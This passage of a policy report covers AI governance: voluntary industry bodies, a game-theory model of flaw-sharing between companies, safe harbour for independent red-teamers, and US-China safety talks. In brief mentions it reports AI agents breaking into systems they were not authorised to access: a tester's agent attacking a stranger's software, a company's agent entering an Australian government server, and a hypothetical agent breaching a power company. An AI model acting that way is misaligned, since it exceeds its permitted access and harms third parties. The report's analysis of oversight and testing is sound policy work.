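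The history of American stock exchanges partly supports both sides. The exchanges wrote rules for their own members for more than a century, and some of those rules were useful enough to survive. But they didn't prevent the abuses that came to light after the crash of 1929, and in 1934 Congress put the exchanges under the supervision of the new SEC. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create new organisations mainly to respond to public worry about a risk.

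To reduce the conflict of interest, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". Institutions that serve the public would run the evaluations. Any agreement would tie funding to access for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The proposal would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start.

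SAFA as planned would give its founders much more control than that. It still seems worth having SAFA start with work that hardly affects who can compete, such as incident forms, test records and auditors' qualifications, if it publishes drafts and lets outsiders comment, as NIST does. Decisions about which models count as frontier models and when companies should slow down together affect competitors directly, so they should wait for a body with a legal mandate and a government supervisor.

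## Why participants withhold information or stay out

Model tests, outside reviews, shared warnings and incident reports depend on someone disclosing information they could have kept private. Whoever discloses it bears most of the downsides, such as legal risk or a lost advantage, while others get most of the benefit. Rival companies and rival governments both face this problem, and researchers who rely on a company's help have their own reasons to withhold information.

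### A disclosure game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each found a flaw that also affects the other's model. Each must decide whether to share its finding before it knows what the other will do. A company that shares loses c = 3, which covers staff time, legal risk and any advantage it gives away. The other company gains b = 5, because it can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it.

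| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A loses 3, B gets 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 5, B loses 3 | Both get 0 |

A is better off by 3 if it withholds, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In a single round of this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had shared.

Companies that expect to find more flaws can make future sharing depend on past sharing. Suppose each shares as long as the other always has, and stops for good after one breach. Let δ be the value a company places on the next round relative to the present one. Continued sharing is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A company that breaks the arrangement gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as a breach if

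**(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b**

With these numbers, each company has to value the next round at least 0.6 times as much as the present one. A company's δ falls if it doubts the next round will happen. If a company would otherwise value the next round at 0.9 but sees a one-in-three chance that the exchange will collapse before then, its δ is exactly 0.6. If it also expects to pull far ahead of its rivals within a year, it will probably stop sharing.

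Legal protection lowers c. If competition law accounts for 2 of the 3 units of c, an exemption would reduce c to 1 and the threshold to 0.2. But withholding would still be the better choice in a single round, so an exemption mainly helps companies that already expect to deal with each other again.

A reporting duty can change even a single decision. If a company that withholds information has a probability p of being caught and fined F, disclosing costs it no more than withholding when p × F ≥ c, where c is the cost of disclosing. With c = 3, the fine must be at least 12 if the chance of detection is 0.25, and at least 60 if it is 0.05. At a 0.25 chance of detection, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is an expected cost of $250,000. A large developer could easily expect an embarrassing report to cost it more. California does keep the reports confidential, which lowers c and makes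 the small penalty somewhat more effective.

The model assumes that each company can see whether the other has shared, but a silent company may simply have nothing to report. Ending cooperation permanently over one breach is also unwise, because the missing warning may only be delayed by legal review. Real companies also aren't identical. If a leading company gains only 2 from a rival's warnings and loses 3 by sending its own, it has a net loss of 1 in every round of mutual sharing and won't join, however patient it is.

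The payoffs also cover only the two companies. A warning can help a hospital avoid an attack, but it may harm members of the public if it leaks. Sharing can benefit the company that shares, since an accident at one company can bring stricter rules for all of them. In that case c may be close to zero or negative, and the companies should share without any agreement or penalty.

### Researchers' dependence on companies

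Academics have little information to trade because universities build few of the most important models. Limited computing power is a large part of the reason. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced chips, while the largest company data centres have hundreds of thousands. The US National AI Research Resource, which began lending computing power to researchers as a pilot in January 2024, relies partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

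Researchers can study downloadable models without anyone's permission, and in some skills these models are only months behind the best closed ones. Studying them is often enough to learn why a safeguard fails, but it doesn't show how millions of people use a closed product or what a company's unreleased model can do.

Companies also fund safety research through grants and free use of their models. The evidence that such support changes findings is much stronger in medicine than in AI. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

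For AI, most of the evidence is about reviewers' ties to companies, which show only that companies have an opportunity to influence findings. METR has criticized Anthropic while using its models free of charge, but that doesn't rule out bias elsewhere. A fair test would compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded reviewers who examined the same model by the same method. Even that test would miss bias in which questions get studied. If companies mainly support work on questions they find comfortable, the literature as a whole will be lopsided even if every funded study is honest.

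Staff move in both directions between companies and government. Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK's AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. Governments need people who have worked on frontier models, and a former employee may be the best person to spot a weak safety claim. But officials who hope to join a company later have a reason not to annoy it. These moves create an opportunity for influence, but showing that influence occurred would require finding decisions that changed as a result.

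Pay also makes it harder for governments to hire experienced AI researchers. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and AI companies often pay these researchers several times that. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million. Governments can't match such offers, but they can give testers access to secret intelligence and to several companies' models, which no single company can do.

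### Legal protection for independent testers

Researchers who test a company's model without an agreement take a personal risk. Safety testers have to try to get around a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of service commonly forbid. The company can close the researcher's account, and the researcher might be sued under American computer fraud or copyright law.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, which would be a commitment not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical one, which would protect the researcher's account. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. The technical safe harbour matters because a researcher who loses access in the middle of a study may have to abandon it, even if the company never threatens legal action.

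Official protection for researchers is patchy. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer fraud law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it fits searching for software security flaws better than studying whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, partly because it thought the main obstacles were other things, such as companies' control of accounts.

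Companies reasonably worry that attackers will call themselves researchers, so a safe harbour could require testers to report serious flaws privately first, avoid other people's data and stop once they have shown that the flaw exists. The safe harbour would bind only the company offering it. If a tester's agent attacked a stranger's software, as happened at AISI in July, Anthropic could promise not to sue the tester, but the software's owner could still sue.

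### What the United States and China have discussed

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that official AI talks then stopped for more than two years. During 2025, contact on AI safety therefore depended mostly on unofficial meetings between scientists and other experts.

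The Geneva meeting went badly partly because of who attended. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials, with the conversation drifting to politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

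Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Within a week both governments agreed to set up an incident channel and to talk again in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

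As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what the recipient should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. A quick message could persuade Beijing that this was an accident, but only if the right official receives it and has some reason to believe it. By early December there was no public sign that the November session had taken place or that either country had sent an alert.

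The governments' stated positions overlap on human control but differ on international rules. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

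The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", and the second wording would leave out minor actions. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no military agreement. Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

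Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Xiao had advised in September against imposing new restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao also criticises Beijing for requesting serious technical talks without publishing an agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the topics.

### What secrecy prevents

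In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and set up Project Glasswing to help other organisations repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for the model. Withholding a powerful hacking tool from a rival makes obvious sense, but Chinese and American companies use some of the same software, so a flaw that a Chinese engineer could have fixed may remain unfixed for everyone.

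Access is also uneven. American and British testers could assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 because its developer lets people download it, while Chinese testers have no comparable way to examine Mythos 5. When China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using the product. Without technical contacts that both sides trust, it is hard to tell whether such a report reflects a real flaw, a misunderstanding or a political move.

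Xiao adds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry meeting could later cause trouble with travel or their employers. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries, which could also help with the "expertise-authority gap", Xiao's term for the fact that the people who understand frontier models mostly work outside government and cannot make commitments for it. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, from the think tank Asia Society, warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the presidents' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

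In US-China AI talks, each side wants to learn some things that the other wants to protect. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send diplomats instead of engineers, who could reveal more technical detail.

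### Exchanging methods without exposing capabilities

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to avoid bargaining. Technical experts from both governments would regularly compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, and how they reduce those risks. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful for its own reasons. The talks would not cover export controls, access to American models or China's policy of releasing open models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they criticise, wants the talks to produce agreements that place some limits on AI development in both countries.

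Nuclear history offers some support for the modest approach. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, so the United States benefited from sharing even if it got nothing in return.

Safety methods are not always so harmless to share. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to plant a hidden weakness. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it safer but also more useful. They compare four kinds of cooperation:

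| Area | Example | A possible danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about the data centre's chips and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country steers the text to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or research software | A partner uses them to build more powerful models |
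| Evaluations | Testing whether a model helps with weapons | The test reveals secret knowledge about weapons |

They judge verification and protocols easier for rivals than the other two. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Verification checks a specific claim, and the parties can limit what the checker sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The two sides could also develop a verification tool in public and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder to plant a backdoor.

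The two governments could share even parts of their evaluations. They could exchange the design of a biology test, including the number of attempts, the marking rules and some harmless sample questions. Each would then write its own dangerous questions and keep its scores private. Neither could be sure that the other had run the test honestly, but each would have a better test. The most urgent protocol is a common definition of a serious incident, because the channel the two presidents have already agreed on can't work properly without one, and the two sides could write it without revealing what their models can do.

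### Countries without frontier companies

Countries with no frontier AI company have much to gain from warnings about model flaws, but they have no frontier models of their own whose flaws they could report in return, so a club of model developers has little reason to admit them. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, contrasts the leaders and technology executives at June's G7 meeting with the UN's scientific panel. Working through the UN gives these countries a say, but the panel can't make a company warn them.

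China offers another route. Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. It has also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Xiao notes that some in Washington see this as a rival to American efforts. A small country may reasonably want Chinese models, American cloud services and safety information from both countries, so it would lose out if joining one group cut it off from the other.

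These countries aren't a single bloc, and they have some useful knowledge. Kenya wrote new tasks for the joint test of agents, and Australia's government holds records of how a frontier company's agent got into one of its servers. A country that runs AI systems in its hospitals and banks will see failures that the developer can't. It could record these failures in a common format and agree with its neighbours to share the records only with companies that send warnings in return.
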